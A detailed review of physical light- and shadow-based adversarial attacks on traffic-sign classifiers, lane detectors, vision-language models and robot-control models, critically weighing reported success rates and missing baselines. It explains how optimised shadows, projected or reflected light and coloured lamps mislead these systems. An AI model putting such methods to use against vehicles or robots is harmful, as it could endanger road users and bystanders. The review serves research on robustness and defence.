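In the digital test at k = 0.43, the attack had a success rate of 98.23% against LISA-CNN and 90.47% against GTSRB-CNN. The success rate is the share of all test images that the classifier got wrong under attack. The table also shows how much light would remain at a point with an original lightness of 80 and the average number of queries for a successful attack.

| k | Light remaining | Success, LISA-CNN | Success, GTSRB-CNN | Queries, LISA-CNN | Queries, GTSRB-CNN |
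|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 7% | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38 | 113 |
| 0.43 | 14% | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 96.04% | 87.15% | 137 | 156 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 88.81% | 80.36% | 196 | 232 |
| 0.70 | 42% | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

Ordinary errors explain very little of this, because the classifiers were 99.63% and 99.00% accurate without shadows. The LISA percentages are consistent with a test set of 733 images. If so, the attack failed on only 13 of them at k = 0.43. Even a weak shadow that left more than two fifths of the light fooled each classifier on at least about two thirds of the images.

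Two choices favoured the attacker. Zhong and colleagues removed every image in which the sign's average lightness was below 120 (about 47 on a scale of 0 to 100), because some signs were already dark or in shadow. The results therefore apply to well-lit signs. They also let the search fit a separate triangle to each image and query the classifier hundreds of times per image. They didn't report how often a random triangle of the same darkness causes an error, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. On US signs at k = 0.20, the search needed an average of 27 queries, which suggests that many dark triangles cause errors.

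### Tests on real signs

The daylight test used one sign, a US speed limit 25. Zhong and colleagues cast the shadow with a piece of cardboard in sunlight and filmed the sign while moving towards it. LISA-CNN misclassified all 220 frames. It labelled 95.91% of them "speed limit 35", so taking the most common label across frames would also have given the wrong answer.

The researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame and gave the classifier only the cropped sign. A car would first have to find the sign with a detector, and the test doesn't show whether the shadow would affect that step. They also didn't report the light level or how often the classifier misread the same sign on video without the shadow. LISA-CNN was 99.63% accurate on test images, so it should have read a clear photograph of a common sign correctly, which makes the shadow the most likely cause of the errors.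 However, all 220 frames come from a single approach to one sign with one shadow on it.

Zhong and colleagues placed four signs in a dark stairwell, lit them with a flashlight from the floor above and filmed them while walking up towards them. Each video had 100 frames.

| Sign | Frames misclassified | Most common wrong label | Frames with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 25 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 88% |
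| Speed limit 30 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 93% |
| Speed limit 35 | 95% | Speed limit 30 | 71% |
| Speed limit 45 | 100% | Signal ahead | 76% |

The missing comparison matters more in the stairwell than outdoors, because a sign lit by a flashlight in the dark looks unlike most photographs in a road-sign dataset, and the classifier might have misclassified it even without the shadow. The result for the speed limit 45 sign is the most doubtful, because LISA-CNN mistook this white rectangular sign for "signal ahead" and sometimes for "pedestrian crossing", which are both diamond-shaped warning signs. A video of the sign under the flashlight without the triangular shadow would have shown how much of this error the shadow caused.

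Zhong and colleagues name two main limits of the shadow attack. It needs one strong light source, because weak light gives a faint shadow and several lamps fill in one another's shadows. It also cannot reliably make the classifier output a label the attacker has chosen. They think this is because a shadow can change a picture in too few ways.

### A shadow that moves with the sun

A fixed object's shadow moves during the day, so an attack could cause errors only around a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour. Zhong and colleagues call this a scheduled attack. They tested it only in simulation, on pictures of eight German speed-limit signs.

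The simulated signs faced south at a latitude of 45 degrees, with the object that cast the shadow one metre in front of them. For each sign, the software found a triangular shadow that would cause a wrong label, then used the sun's position at 8:30 in the morning to calculate the shape and position of the object needed to cast it. It then computed the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35. All eight signs were misclassified around 8:30, for between dozens of seconds and several minutes.

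In one example, the classifier identified a speed limit 30 sign correctly until 8:28:07. It then classified the sign as "speed limit 80" for two minutes and "speed limit 20" for another 46 seconds, before classifying it correctly again. The effect is short because the shadow moves. At an equinox, a shadow in this arrangement would slide sideways by about 1.7 centimetres a minute at 8:30, so it would move less than 5 centimetres during the whole period of error.

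Zhong and colleagues write that the effect would return at the same time on later days if the weather stayed similar, but this also depends on the season. Near an equinox, the shadow at 8:30 would land about 3 centimetres from where it fell the day before, because the sun's height at a given hour changes noticeably from day to day. Near a solstice, the shadow would hardly move. The simulation covered ten minutes of a single morning and did not test whether the attack still works after such a shift.

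### One shadow for a whole approach

A car's camera records a sign many times as the car approaches, and one shadow has to work in most of those views. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested shadows on the German dataset, which contains 1,306 sequences of 30 frames, each recorded as a car approached one sign. They kept 15% of the sequences, about 196, for testing. They counted an attack as successful only if a single shadow design made GTSRB-CNN misclassify at least a set number of the 30 frames. Without shadows, the classifier was 97.3% accurate.

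A genetic algorithm chose the shadow's corners and darkness to make the classifier err and to change the attention map of a second network, a vision transformer trained with the DINO method. The idea is that a shadow over the most informative part of a sign should cause errors from more distances. The table shows the share of sequences in which the attack succeeded.

| Misclassified frames required | Triangle, without attention | Triangle, with attention | Four-sided, without attention | Four-sided, with attention |
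|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 30 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| 27 of 30 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

The stricter rule lowers the success rate considerably. A triangle that had to work in nearly every frame succeeded on about half of the sequences. Zhong and colleagues' triangles, which each had to fool the same kind of classifier on one picture, succeeded 90.47% of the time. The stricter rule is still lenient in letting the wrong label change from frame to frame. If 17 wrong frames split 9 to 8 between two labels, the correct label still has the most votes, with 13.

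The simulated shadow also behaves differently from a real one. The software crops every frame to the sign and enlarges it to the same size, so a shadow on a real sign would cover the same part of every picture. The simulated shadow instead spreads across the sign as the car approaches, for example growing from 60% to 100% of its full size. The algorithm can also choose any darkness from a k of 0.9 down to 0.3, whereas an attacker outdoors is limited to the darkness that the sun and sky produce.

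The benefit of the attention map is also uncertain. As printed, the classifier part of the score is lowest when the classifier is confident in the correct label, and the algorithm keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. This may be a misprint, but if the software works as printed, the version without attention was favoring shadows that left the classifier confident in the correct label, and the comparison exaggerates what attention adds. MohajerAnsari and colleagues did no physical test, so Zhong and colleagues' five short videos remain the main evidence that one real shadow can mislead a classifier throughout the approach to a sign.

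### Newer classifiers

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are small and old, but simulated shadows also affect larger networks. Two further studies from the same research group measured accuracy on German signs with and without the shadows: *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) and *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026).

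| Network | Type | Study | Accuracy without shadow | Accuracy with shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | Convolutional | 2025 | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| ViT-small | Transformer | 2025 | 96.2% | 23.1% |
| NVILA-8B | Vision-language | 2025 | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 2026 | 96.0% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-34 | Convolutional | 2026 | 96.1% | 56.7% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 2026 | 99.5% | 71.1% |
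| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 2026 | 99.0% | 68.1% |

The 2026 study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested whether shadows optimised on one network transfer to others. Shadows optimised on GTSRB-CNN reduced the accuracy of the four newer networks by 28 to 39 percentage points. On US signs, shadows optimised on LISA-CNN reduced it by 38 to 40 points. An attacker could therefore prepare a shadow on an old public model and have a reasonable chance of fooling a different one, at least in simulation. Random shadows would probably cause some of the same errors, but the study did not test them.

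The 2025 results are harder to compare, because it is unclear whether MohajerAnsari and colleagues optimised the shadows separately for each network. If they optimised them for ViT-small, its accuracy of 23.1% reflects a direct attack, and its gap to the larger ViT-B/16 is weak evidence about the two designs. In the most encouraging result, six vision-language models trained further on road signs kept 80% to 87% accuracy under shadows, compared with 88% to 99% without them. These models may be more robust, or the shadows may have been more effective against the other networks because they were optimised for them. Neither study reports how dark its shadows were.

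Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, compared shadows with small patches of light and simulated obstructions, all in digital tests. They used the German signs and a second dataset called PTSD, and tested both specialised sign classifiers and general convolutional networks. All three kinds of change achieved high success rates. Networks with a spatial transformer held up best, particularly against the changes in lighting. A spatial transformer is a component that learns to crop, rotate and rescale a picture before the rest of the network classifies it. It can centre and straighten a sign but does not remove a shadow, so its advantage against lighting is not obvious from its design. (Retraining on random shadows also helps, as Zhong and colleagues found.)

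### Bright gaps that look like lane markings

These sign studies all gave the classifier an image cropped to the sign, so none tested whether a shadow can hide a sign from a detector. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) does attack object detectors, but its shadows are gaps in a lidar sensor's data, not areas with less visible light. Shadows also affect lane detection, another driving task, in which a network finds the painted lines that a car should stay between.

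*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised in 2026) describes an attack in which sunlight passes through openings in a roadside screen and forms bright stripes, called negative shadows, inside the screen's shadow. A lane detector may detect the stripes as painted lines.

A genetic algorithm chose each stripe's width, length, angle and distance from the real line. It scored each stripe by how much of the stripe three lane detectors marked as a line, and by how many detectors the stripe fooled. Long stripes that were about as wide as a real marking and nearly parallel to it fooled all three.

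The study attributes this to software that removes shadows before lane detection and treats bright areas inside a shadow as normally lit road. Its experiments do not isolate this cause. The digital search added 25 to the stripe's lightness but did not darken the road around it, so the detectors made the same mistake without a simulated shadow. A simpler explanation is that a long, thin, bright stripe on a road looks like a painted line.

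The next tests used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. One false line did not make the car leave its path, because the system followed the kerb or the real markings instead. Two parallel stripes worked better, since openpilot detected the space between them as a lane. The tests covered three situations (a left turn, a road with oncoming traffic and a road with a bus stop beside it) at five speeds from 10 to 60 miles an hour. With stripes 35 metres long, the attack succeeded in 93.33% of cases, which is consistent with success in 14 of the 15 combinations of situation and speed. Shorter stripes succeeded less often, and faster cars generally required longer ones.

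On a model road 1.65 metres long, the openpilot device mistook brighter stripes for lane lines sooner. It first did so after 63.5 centimetres at about 40 lux, and after 10 centimetres at about 757 lux.

The full-scale test took place in sunlight on a closed site, with openpilot steering a real car. The system first recognised the painted lines, then switched to the two bright stripes and steered the car into cardboard barriers. Unlike the tests on road signs, this one covered the whole chain from the camera to the steering. But the study describes only one drive and no comparison drive without the stripes. It also gives the gap between the painted lines as 1.6 metres, which is narrower than the Honda Civic used in the test and about half the width of an ordinary lane. The system may stop following real markings more easily when they are that close together.

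People who watched simulated driving videos failed to notice the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. In the clear-day videos, they reported something unusual in 20% of trials with the stripes and 14% without them, a small difference. The simulated car moved at only about 10 kilometres an hour in the clear-day attack video. The viewers judged only how the road looked, but a driver might also notice the car starting to leave its lane.

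## What can a spotlight or reflected sunlight do?

Some light-based attacks shine a plain shape or a single colour, rather than a computed pattern, onto an object. Three numbers describe a circle of white light (two for its centre and one for its radius), and about nine describe a coloured triangle. With so few settings, searching for good ones may matter little, and almost any unusual light might cause the same errors.

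A light attack can reach a high success rate through many tries, even if its effect is weak. Suppose a randomly placed spot of light changes a classifier's label 5% of the time. An attacker who can test 40 independent spots on a stored image has an 87% chance of finding one that works, since 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87. Measuring what optimisation adds therefore requires a comparison with random light, ideally with the same number of tries.

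### Coloured sunlight from a mirror

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a target. A transparent plastic sheet coloured the light and a paper cut-out shaped it. They wanted an attack that works by day, when sunlight overwhelms most lamps and projectors. The reflected light gets stronger as the sun does, and without the coloured sheet, a flat mirror could almost double the light on a sunlit sign.

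The software builds every shape from a circle, using a centre, a radius and two or three angles. Each angle marks a point on the circle, and the software then adds points directly opposite one or more of them. Two angles give a right-angled triangle or a rectangle, and three give a pentagon or a hexagon. The other settings are the red, green and blue values and the opacity, which is how strongly the colour covers the picture. A triangle therefore has nine numbers to optimise.

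Wang and colleagues searched with particle swarm optimization, the method Zhong and colleagues used for shadows. Their swarm had 50 circles with 50 shapes on each. An extra velocity term pulled the search towards the circle whose shapes did best in total, because a circle where many shapes work probably covers a sensitive part of the picture.

On a stored image, the search can choose any of about 17 million colours, but a physical attacker has only a few coloured sheets. Wang and colleagues also found that the reflected light was a different colour from the sheet, which could make the attack fail. They therefore measured the colour each of seven sheets reflected and searched only those colours.

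In digital tests on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, triangles changed the label 98.0% of the time on average across six convolutional networks, hexagons 99.5% and thin lines 77.9%. On 200 images of stop signs, every shape succeeded against GTSRB-CNN every time, while success against LISA-CNN rose from 68.5% with triangles to 97.5% with hexagons. Targeted attacks succeeded only 18% to 23% of the time on the one network tested.

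Some of the simulated light is physically impossible. The software mixes the chosen colour into the picture at an opacity of up to 0.7, which can darken a pixel. For example, mixing pure blue into a white pixel at 0.7 can lower its red value from 240 to 72, whereas real blue light would leave the red value unchanged or raise it.

White light avoids this problem, and Wang and colleagues used white triangles for their comparison with random search.

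| Network | Random search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.2% | 95.4% |
| VGG16 | 79.2% | 94.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.5% | 94.6% |
| ResNeXt50 | 78.2% | 93.0% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 90.7% | 97.9% |

The random search had an average success rate of 81.5%, and the swarm reduced the average failure rate from 18.5% to 4.9%. The paper does not report how many triangles the random search could try on each image. If it could try many, the 81.5% average overstates how often a single random triangle works. The swarm also starts with 2,500 random shapes and stops if any of them changes the label, so some of its successes may have involved no optimisation.

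For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed six of the photographs, lit them with rectangles optimised on ResNet50, and photographed them from 2 metres away. They took 48 photographs in sunlight and 48 with a flashlight, which fits one for each combination of six pictures and eight colours (seven sheets and plain white). The attack succeeded in 39 of the sunlight photographs (81.25%) and 42 of the flashlight ones (87.5%). Only nine photographs failed in sunlight, so the choice of colour cannot have mattered much there.

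The attack had exactly the same success rates against VGG16 and DenseNet121 as against ResNet50 in both kinds of light. In the digital test, rectangles optimised on ResNet50 fooled these two networks only 44% to 45% of the time. Real light may have disturbed the pictures more than simulated light did, or some of the printed pictures may have been hard to classify even without the added light. Photographs of the unlit prints would have shown whether they were. Wang and colleagues also show a real stop sign under reflected light, but give no success rate for it.

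### Spots of white light

Spotlights need even less preparation. In *Light can be Dangerous*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed AdvSL, which models a spotlight flashlight's beam using settings that an attacker can physically control. Much like AdvLB, it searches for a harmful combination of settings with repeated random restarts. Its success rate reached 93.7% in digital tests and 84% outdoors against a traffic-sign classifier. Li and colleagues describe the attack as robust in dimmer light and merely feasible in bright light.

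*Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* tested a circle of white light on road signs. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how the light changes each part of a sign, since a dark letter and a red border respond differently. They then used zeroth-order optimisation to choose the circle's position. Zhong and colleagues had abandoned this method for shadows because the estimated gradient kept vanishing, but in this attack the software restarted from a random position whenever the gradient vanished.

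In the digital test, bright pictures counted as daytime and dark ones as night. The table gives results for one of the two classifiers tested on each dataset.

| Signs | Accuracy without added light | Success, 40 queries | Success, 120 queries | Success, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, day | 98.5% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| German, night | 98.8% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| US, day | 99.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
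| US, night | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the successes came within 40 queries, which suggests that harmful circles are common. Most circles could still be harmless, because 40 tries can turn a small chance of success into a large one. More complicated shapes did not help within a fixed number of queries. On about 100 US signs with 120 queries each, circles succeeded 63.2% of the time and triangles 29.5%. The researchers suggest this is because circles are easier to compute and perhaps rarer in the training pictures.

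The researchers tested the attack on four signs in use on a university campus. They recorded a 20-second video of light falling on each sign, adjusted the prediction network to match, and computed where to put the circle. The classifier misread all four signs, both by day, when a round mirror reflected sunlight onto them, and at night, when the light came from a flashlight. For one sign, its confidence in the wrong label was 62% by day and 99% at night. These results are demonstrations, because the paper gives no count of photographs and no test of randomly placed circles.

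### One colour over the whole object

In *Adversarial Color Projection*, Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) used a projector as a coloured lamp. Their attack, AdvCP, uses particle swarm optimisation to choose a polygon, a colour and an intensity. In digital tests, it fooled ResNet50 on 97.6% of 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

Intensity had the largest effect. The success rate rose from 24.6% at an intensity of 0.1 to 61.9% at 0.3, 85.1% at 0.5 and 97.5% at 0.8. The exact colour mattered less. When Hu and colleagues tried 27 fixed colours, the success rate ranged from 77.8% for mid-grey to 98.1% for magenta. Fixing the colour at magenta therefore worked at least as well as searching for a colour. It is unclear whether the swarm still optimised the other settings in this test, so these figures don't show how well a completely fixed light would work.

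For the physical tests, Hu and colleagues lit the whole object, because a smaller polygon would be more conspicuous. They therefore had to search only for colour and intensity, not position or shape. All 74 indoor photographs, of objects including a broom, a jersey and a street sign, fooled ResNet50. Outdoors, 92 of 112 photographs of a street sign (82.14%) fooled it.

The results do not include comparisons with plain white light or a randomly chosen colour, the obvious baselines for a uniformly lit object. Nichols and Jasper's results with plain white light show why such baselines matter.

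The transfer results are another reason for caution. Hu and colleagues ran seven other networks on the digital examples that had fooled ResNet50, and each network misread between 53% and 82% of them. For the physical photographs, the range was 91% to 100%. As with the reflected sunlight, light computed for one network seemed to transfer far better in the real world than in simulation. A colour computed for ResNet50 should not be especially good at fooling AlexNet or GoogLeNet, yet both misread every physical example. Strong coloured light on a sign is probably difficult for all of these networks, whichever colour is chosen for the attack.

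### Triangles of light and vision-language models

The networks in these studies had learned a fixed list of labels, whereas vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, attacked such models with simulated relighting. They described the light as a sum of soft spots, each with a position, brightness and radius, and used an image-generating model to redraw the photograph under those lights. An evolution strategy then adjusted the spots to lower the attacked model's confidence in the correct label. Two extra terms in the optimization objective kept the picture close to the original and stopped the spots from merging. The attack changes the lighting of the whole scene, but the lighting does not have to be reproduced with real lamps.

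*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* took the idea to real scenes with an attack called MSLA. It shines one coloured triangle, described by nine numbers: two for the centre of a circle, one for its radius, three for the colour and three for the angles of the corners. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side. A genetic algorithm looks for the triangle with the lowest score:

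$$\mathcal{L}=\log(p+\epsilon)-H$$

Here p is the model's probability for the correct label, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. H is the entropy, which grows as the model spreads its probability over more labels. The score therefore favours triangles that make the correct label unlikely and spread the remaining probability among the other labels.

The researchers computed the triangles on CLIP models, then tested the altered pictures on larger models that caption images and answer questions. They used GPT-4 to grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under this attack and three earlier kinds of attack.

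| Model | No attack | White circle | Shadow | Simulated relighting | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 68% | 67% | 48% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 63% | 64% | 43% | 26% |
| OpenFlamingo | 45% | 39% | 44% | 19% | 3% |
| BLIP-2, smaller | 63% | 58% | 50% | 38% | 6% |
| BLIP-2, larger | 54% | 53% | 54% | 33% | 10% |
| InstructBLIP | 68% | 64% | 62% | 44% | 15% |

Caption scores fell less, from 70–79% to 42–59%. In one example, a model described a swan as a kite. All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, so they are far behind current ones.

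White circles and shadows hardly affected most of these models, so not every change of light makes them fail. However, the MSLA triangle could be a strong colour, or a dark one that no lamp can produce, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search. The results also don't include a test with random triangles of the same size and opacity.

An experiment that varied the search objective gives better evidence that optimisation matters. The four CLIP models kept 16% to 53% accuracy when the genetic algorithm minimised only the probability p, and 11% to 36% when it used the full score. Both searches used the same kind of triangle, so the attack's improvement came from choosing triangles more effectively.

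For the physical tests, the researchers shone a flashlight through a coloured sheet and a triangular cut-out, filmed each scene for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod, and measured the share of frames that each CLIP model misclassified. The digital results predicted the physical ranking poorly. OpenAI's CLIP had been the most vulnerable model in the digital test, with 11% accuracy, but was among the more resistant ones under real light. EVA-CLIP had been the most resistant digitally, with 36% accuracy, but misclassified a larger share of the filmed frames than OpenAI's CLIP.

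The captioning and question-answering tests with real light consist only of individual examples. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase or a computer mouse for a remote control. These examples show that the errors can happen with real light, but not how often they happen or whether a triangle in another place would also have caused them.

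### Coloured lamps and robot arms

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the red ball in the bin", into movements. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked such models with a single lamp aimed at the workspace. Their method, FLARE, treats the model as a black box. They also compared the attack with random lighting, which most of the other studies did not do.

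FLARE adjusts the lamp's hue, saturation, colour brightness, intensity, height and beam angle. The lamp cannot move sideways, and its settings stay the same throughout the evaluation. The same combination of settings therefore has to disrupt many tasks, whereas AdvCP and MSLA could fit their light to each picture.

For each setting, the simulator runs the robot and compares its path with the path it takes under normal light. The score for one episode is

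$$L=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\|P_t-P'_t\|+2\,\|P_T-P'_T\|+5F$$

P and P′ are the positions of the robot's hand under normal light and under the attack, S is the number of steps, and T is the final step. F is 1 if the robot fails the task and 0 if it succeeds. A high score means the robot failed and its hand strayed far from its normal path.

Every trial requires several simulated robot runs, so FLARE uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. It first tries 50 random settings and divides them into good and bad ones. It then favours settings that resemble the good ones more than the bad ones, and updates this division as results come in. The search lasts 300 trials, which took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card.

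In simulation, Watanabe and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a small model from 2025, on three sets of ten tasks, with 500 episodes per set. For the random comparison, they drew new lamp settings for every episode. The last two columns show how far the hand strayed at its furthest point, averaged over the episodes that the attack turned from success to failure.

| Task set | Success, normal light | Success, random lamp | Success, optimised lamp | Deviation, random lamp | Deviation, optimised lamp |
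|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 21.7 cm | 50.5 cm |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 44.6 cm | 75.2 cm |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 37.0 cm | 83.8 cm |

Random lamps accounted for 62–91% of the fall in success. Optimisation removed the remaining successes, but its more distinctive effect was to make the robot's hand stray about twice as far on two of the three task sets. Optimising the lamp would therefore add little for an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, but could be more useful for making it hit something nearby. The success rate of OpenVLA, a larger model from 2024, fell from 55–84% to 2–11% under the optimised lamp, but Watanabe and colleagues report no random-lamp results for it.

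Watanabe and colleagues draw a similar conclusion themselves. They argue that these models generalise too poorly for the results to reveal a special weakness to attacks, and write that "any attacks may succeed" under such circumstances. Their SmolVLA had also learned the tasks without any artificial variation in colour or brightness, and with simulated shadows and reflections switched off. (Adding such variation in training restored most of the lost success, though changing hues at random made the model worse at telling colours apart.)

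Other robot models perform better in bad light. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 53.5% success for its model under extreme but unoptimised simulated lighting, though lighting was still the model's weakest category. In one dim scene, the robot reached the bowl it was meant to move but knocked it down beside the plate, and in another it never got the bowl out of a cabinet.

The hardware test used a small six-jointed arm with two cameras. Watanabe and colleagues computed several candidate lamps in simulation, limited to red, green or blue, and kept the one that disrupted the real robot most. One task was to put a red ball in a bin, and the other was to pick the red or the blue ball as instructed.

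| Model | Task | Trials | Success, normal light | Success, selected lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | One ball | 40 | 67.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | Choose by colour | 80 | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| π0.5 | One ball | 40 | 77.5% | 25.0% |
| π0.5 | Choose by colour | 80 | 47.5% | 18.8% |

These differences are too large to be chance. SmolVLA grasped the wrong ball in only 22% of its failures under the lamp, so the coloured light did not simply make it confuse red with blue. But the hardware test has no random lamp for comparison, and the simulation results suggest that an arbitrary bright red or blue light might have had most of the same effect.

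*ThinkingVLA* (2026) gives a rough idea of how unoptimised coloured light affects a real robot. The researchers lit the whole workspace with blue, red, pink, green or warm white light and ran 25 trials per task, five in each colour. On the two most affected tasks, which both required finding particular blocks, their model succeeded in 48% and 68% of trials and did better than the other models they tested. The robot, model and lamps all differed from those in the FLARE tests, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much optimising the light adds to an attack.

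Dimming the room may have very little effect. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four robot models, including SmolVLA and π0.5, on the same type of arm that Watanabe and colleagues used, and cut the light on the workspace to about one eleventh. The cameras compensated so well that the recorded images were barely darker. Watanabe and colleagues also left automatic exposure and colour correction on, but their coloured lamp still disrupted the robot. These corrections normally apply to the whole image, so they can offset a dimmer room but cannot fully remove coloured light that falls on only part of the scene.

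## How do ambient light and distance limit these attacks?

A projector has to compete with the light already on the object. If it adds P lux to a surface that already receives A lux, a lit point sends back r times as much light as an unlit point of the same paint:

$$r=\frac{A+P}{A}$$

The paint's reflectance cancels out, so r is the largest contrast the projector can create on one colour of paint. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested SLAP, the projector attack on stop signs, they measured about 800 lux of white projector light on the sign. The table shows the effect of 800 lux at three levels of ambient light. The last column assumes a camera with a tone curve of γ = 2.2 that records the point as 100 out of 255 without projector light.

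| Ambient light | Typical setting | r | Recorded value of the lit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | Dimmed lecture theatre | 7.7 | 252 |
| 600 lux | Brightly lit room | 2.3 | 147 |
| 18,000 lux | Sunny day | 1.04 | 102 |

On the sunny day, the projector changes the recorded value by only two levels. SLAP's optimisation randomly varies the sign's brightness by up to 13 levels to imitate ordinary changes in a scene, so such changes would hide a two-level pattern.

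To produce a contrast ratio r under ambient light A, an attacker must add (r − 1)A of light, so the light needed grows in proportion to the ambient light. At 18,000 lux, a contrast ratio of 7.7 takes 120,000 lux of added light, or about 43,000 lumens landing on a sign 0.6 metres square. The projector in the SLAP tests emitted about 2,200 lumens, and fewer than 300 of them would have landed on a square of that size.

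### Distance from the projector to the sign

If the lens setting stays the same, doubling a projector's distance spreads its light over four times the area, so the lux on the sign drops to a quarter. This lowers the contrast ratio r as much as quadrupling the ambient light would. For example, the 800 lux measured at 2 metres would become 200 lux at 4 metres and 50 lux at 8 metres. With 120 lux of ambient light, r would fall from 7.7 to 2.7 and then to 1.4.

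Even at 2 metres, most of the light missed the sign. At 800 lux, 2,200 lumens covers about 2.75 square metres, more than seven times the area of a 0.6-metre square. A lens with a higher throw ratio (distance divided by picture width) has a narrower beam and wastes less light.

Lovisotto and colleagues used the throw ratios and rated lumens of two other projectors to estimate how far away each could still put 800 lux on the sign. They calculated 7.5 metres for a 5,000-lumen projector and 13 metres for a 12,000-lumen one. These distances are untested estimates for 120 lux of ambient light. For the same contrast at 400 lux, they would shrink to about 4 and 7 metres. In sunlight of 18,000 lux, neither projector could produce that contrast across the whole sign at any distance, because it would take 43,000 lumens, far more than either emits.

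The estimates may be too low for an easily fooled network, though. YOLOv3 missed the sign in 96.5% of frames even when r was 3.7. At 120 lux, reaching that contrast requires 320 lux of added light, which the two projectors could deliver from about 12 and 21 metres if the pattern stayed sharp and aligned.

### SLAP at five light levels

Lovisotto and colleagues tested SLAP in a lecture theatre, using the ceiling lights and a floodlight to set the ambient light. At each light level, they fitted a new colour model and computed new patterns. The table shows the share of video frames in which each network failed to recognise the stop sign. Each percentage comes from several thousand frames of the same sign.

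| Ambient light | r | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 180 lux | 5.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 lux | 2.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.79% | 69.05% |

(For the two classifiers, the paper also gives a second set of figures without explaining the difference. In that set, Gtsrb-CNN fails on 48.0% of frames at 300 lux and 7.2% at 600, and Lisa-CNN on 100% and 57.5%.)

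Some networks need much more ambient light than others to resist projected-light attacks. Mask R-CNN recovered between 180 and 300 lux, while Lisa-CNN still failed on most frames at 600 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection in a window. Light projected onto the face of a sign leaves its outline intact, which may explain part of Mask R-CNN's resistance.

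The contrast between projected and ambient light matters more than the amount of projector light because cameras adjust their exposure automatically. When the room's light rose from 120 to 600 lux, the webcam used to fit the colour model shortened its exposure from 33 to 9 milliseconds. The unlit sign therefore looked about equally bright in every recording, but at 600 lux the projector's constant 800 lux contributed less than a third as much to the picture as it had at 120 lux.

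The attack had already weakened in simulation as the ambient light increased. Between 120 and 600 lux, the optimisation's final loss, which is low when the network no longer recognises the sign, rose from 0.09 to 1.80 for YOLOv3 and from 0.08 to 5.92 for Mask R-CNN. In brighter light, the search could not find a good pattern among the colours still available, so a more accurate colour model would probably not have made the attack succeed.

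Lovisotto and colleagues also used the same videos to test each network on the patterns computed for the other three. This control, which is not in the main results, shows how often Gtsrb-CNN fails when the light on the sign was not designed to fool it. The figures below come from the control.

| Ambient light | Gtsrb-CNN's own pattern | YOLOv3's pattern | Mask R-CNN's pattern | Lisa-CNN's pattern |
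|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| 300 lux | 48.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| 440 lux | 43.7% | 40.3% | 41.1% | 26.4% |
| 600 lux | 7.2% | 32.5% | 5.3% | 8.6% |

At 120 lux, the details of the pattern account for nearly all of the failures. At 440 lux, patterns computed for two unrelated detectors fooled Gtsrb-CNN almost as often as its own patterns did, so most of those failures probably had another cause. One possibility is glare from the floodlight, which stood close to the sign at the brighter settings. The published baseline without projection covers only the 180 lux setting, where Lisa-CNN made a few errors and the other networks hardly any. It therefore doesn't show how much of the 56% at 440 lux is due to the attack.

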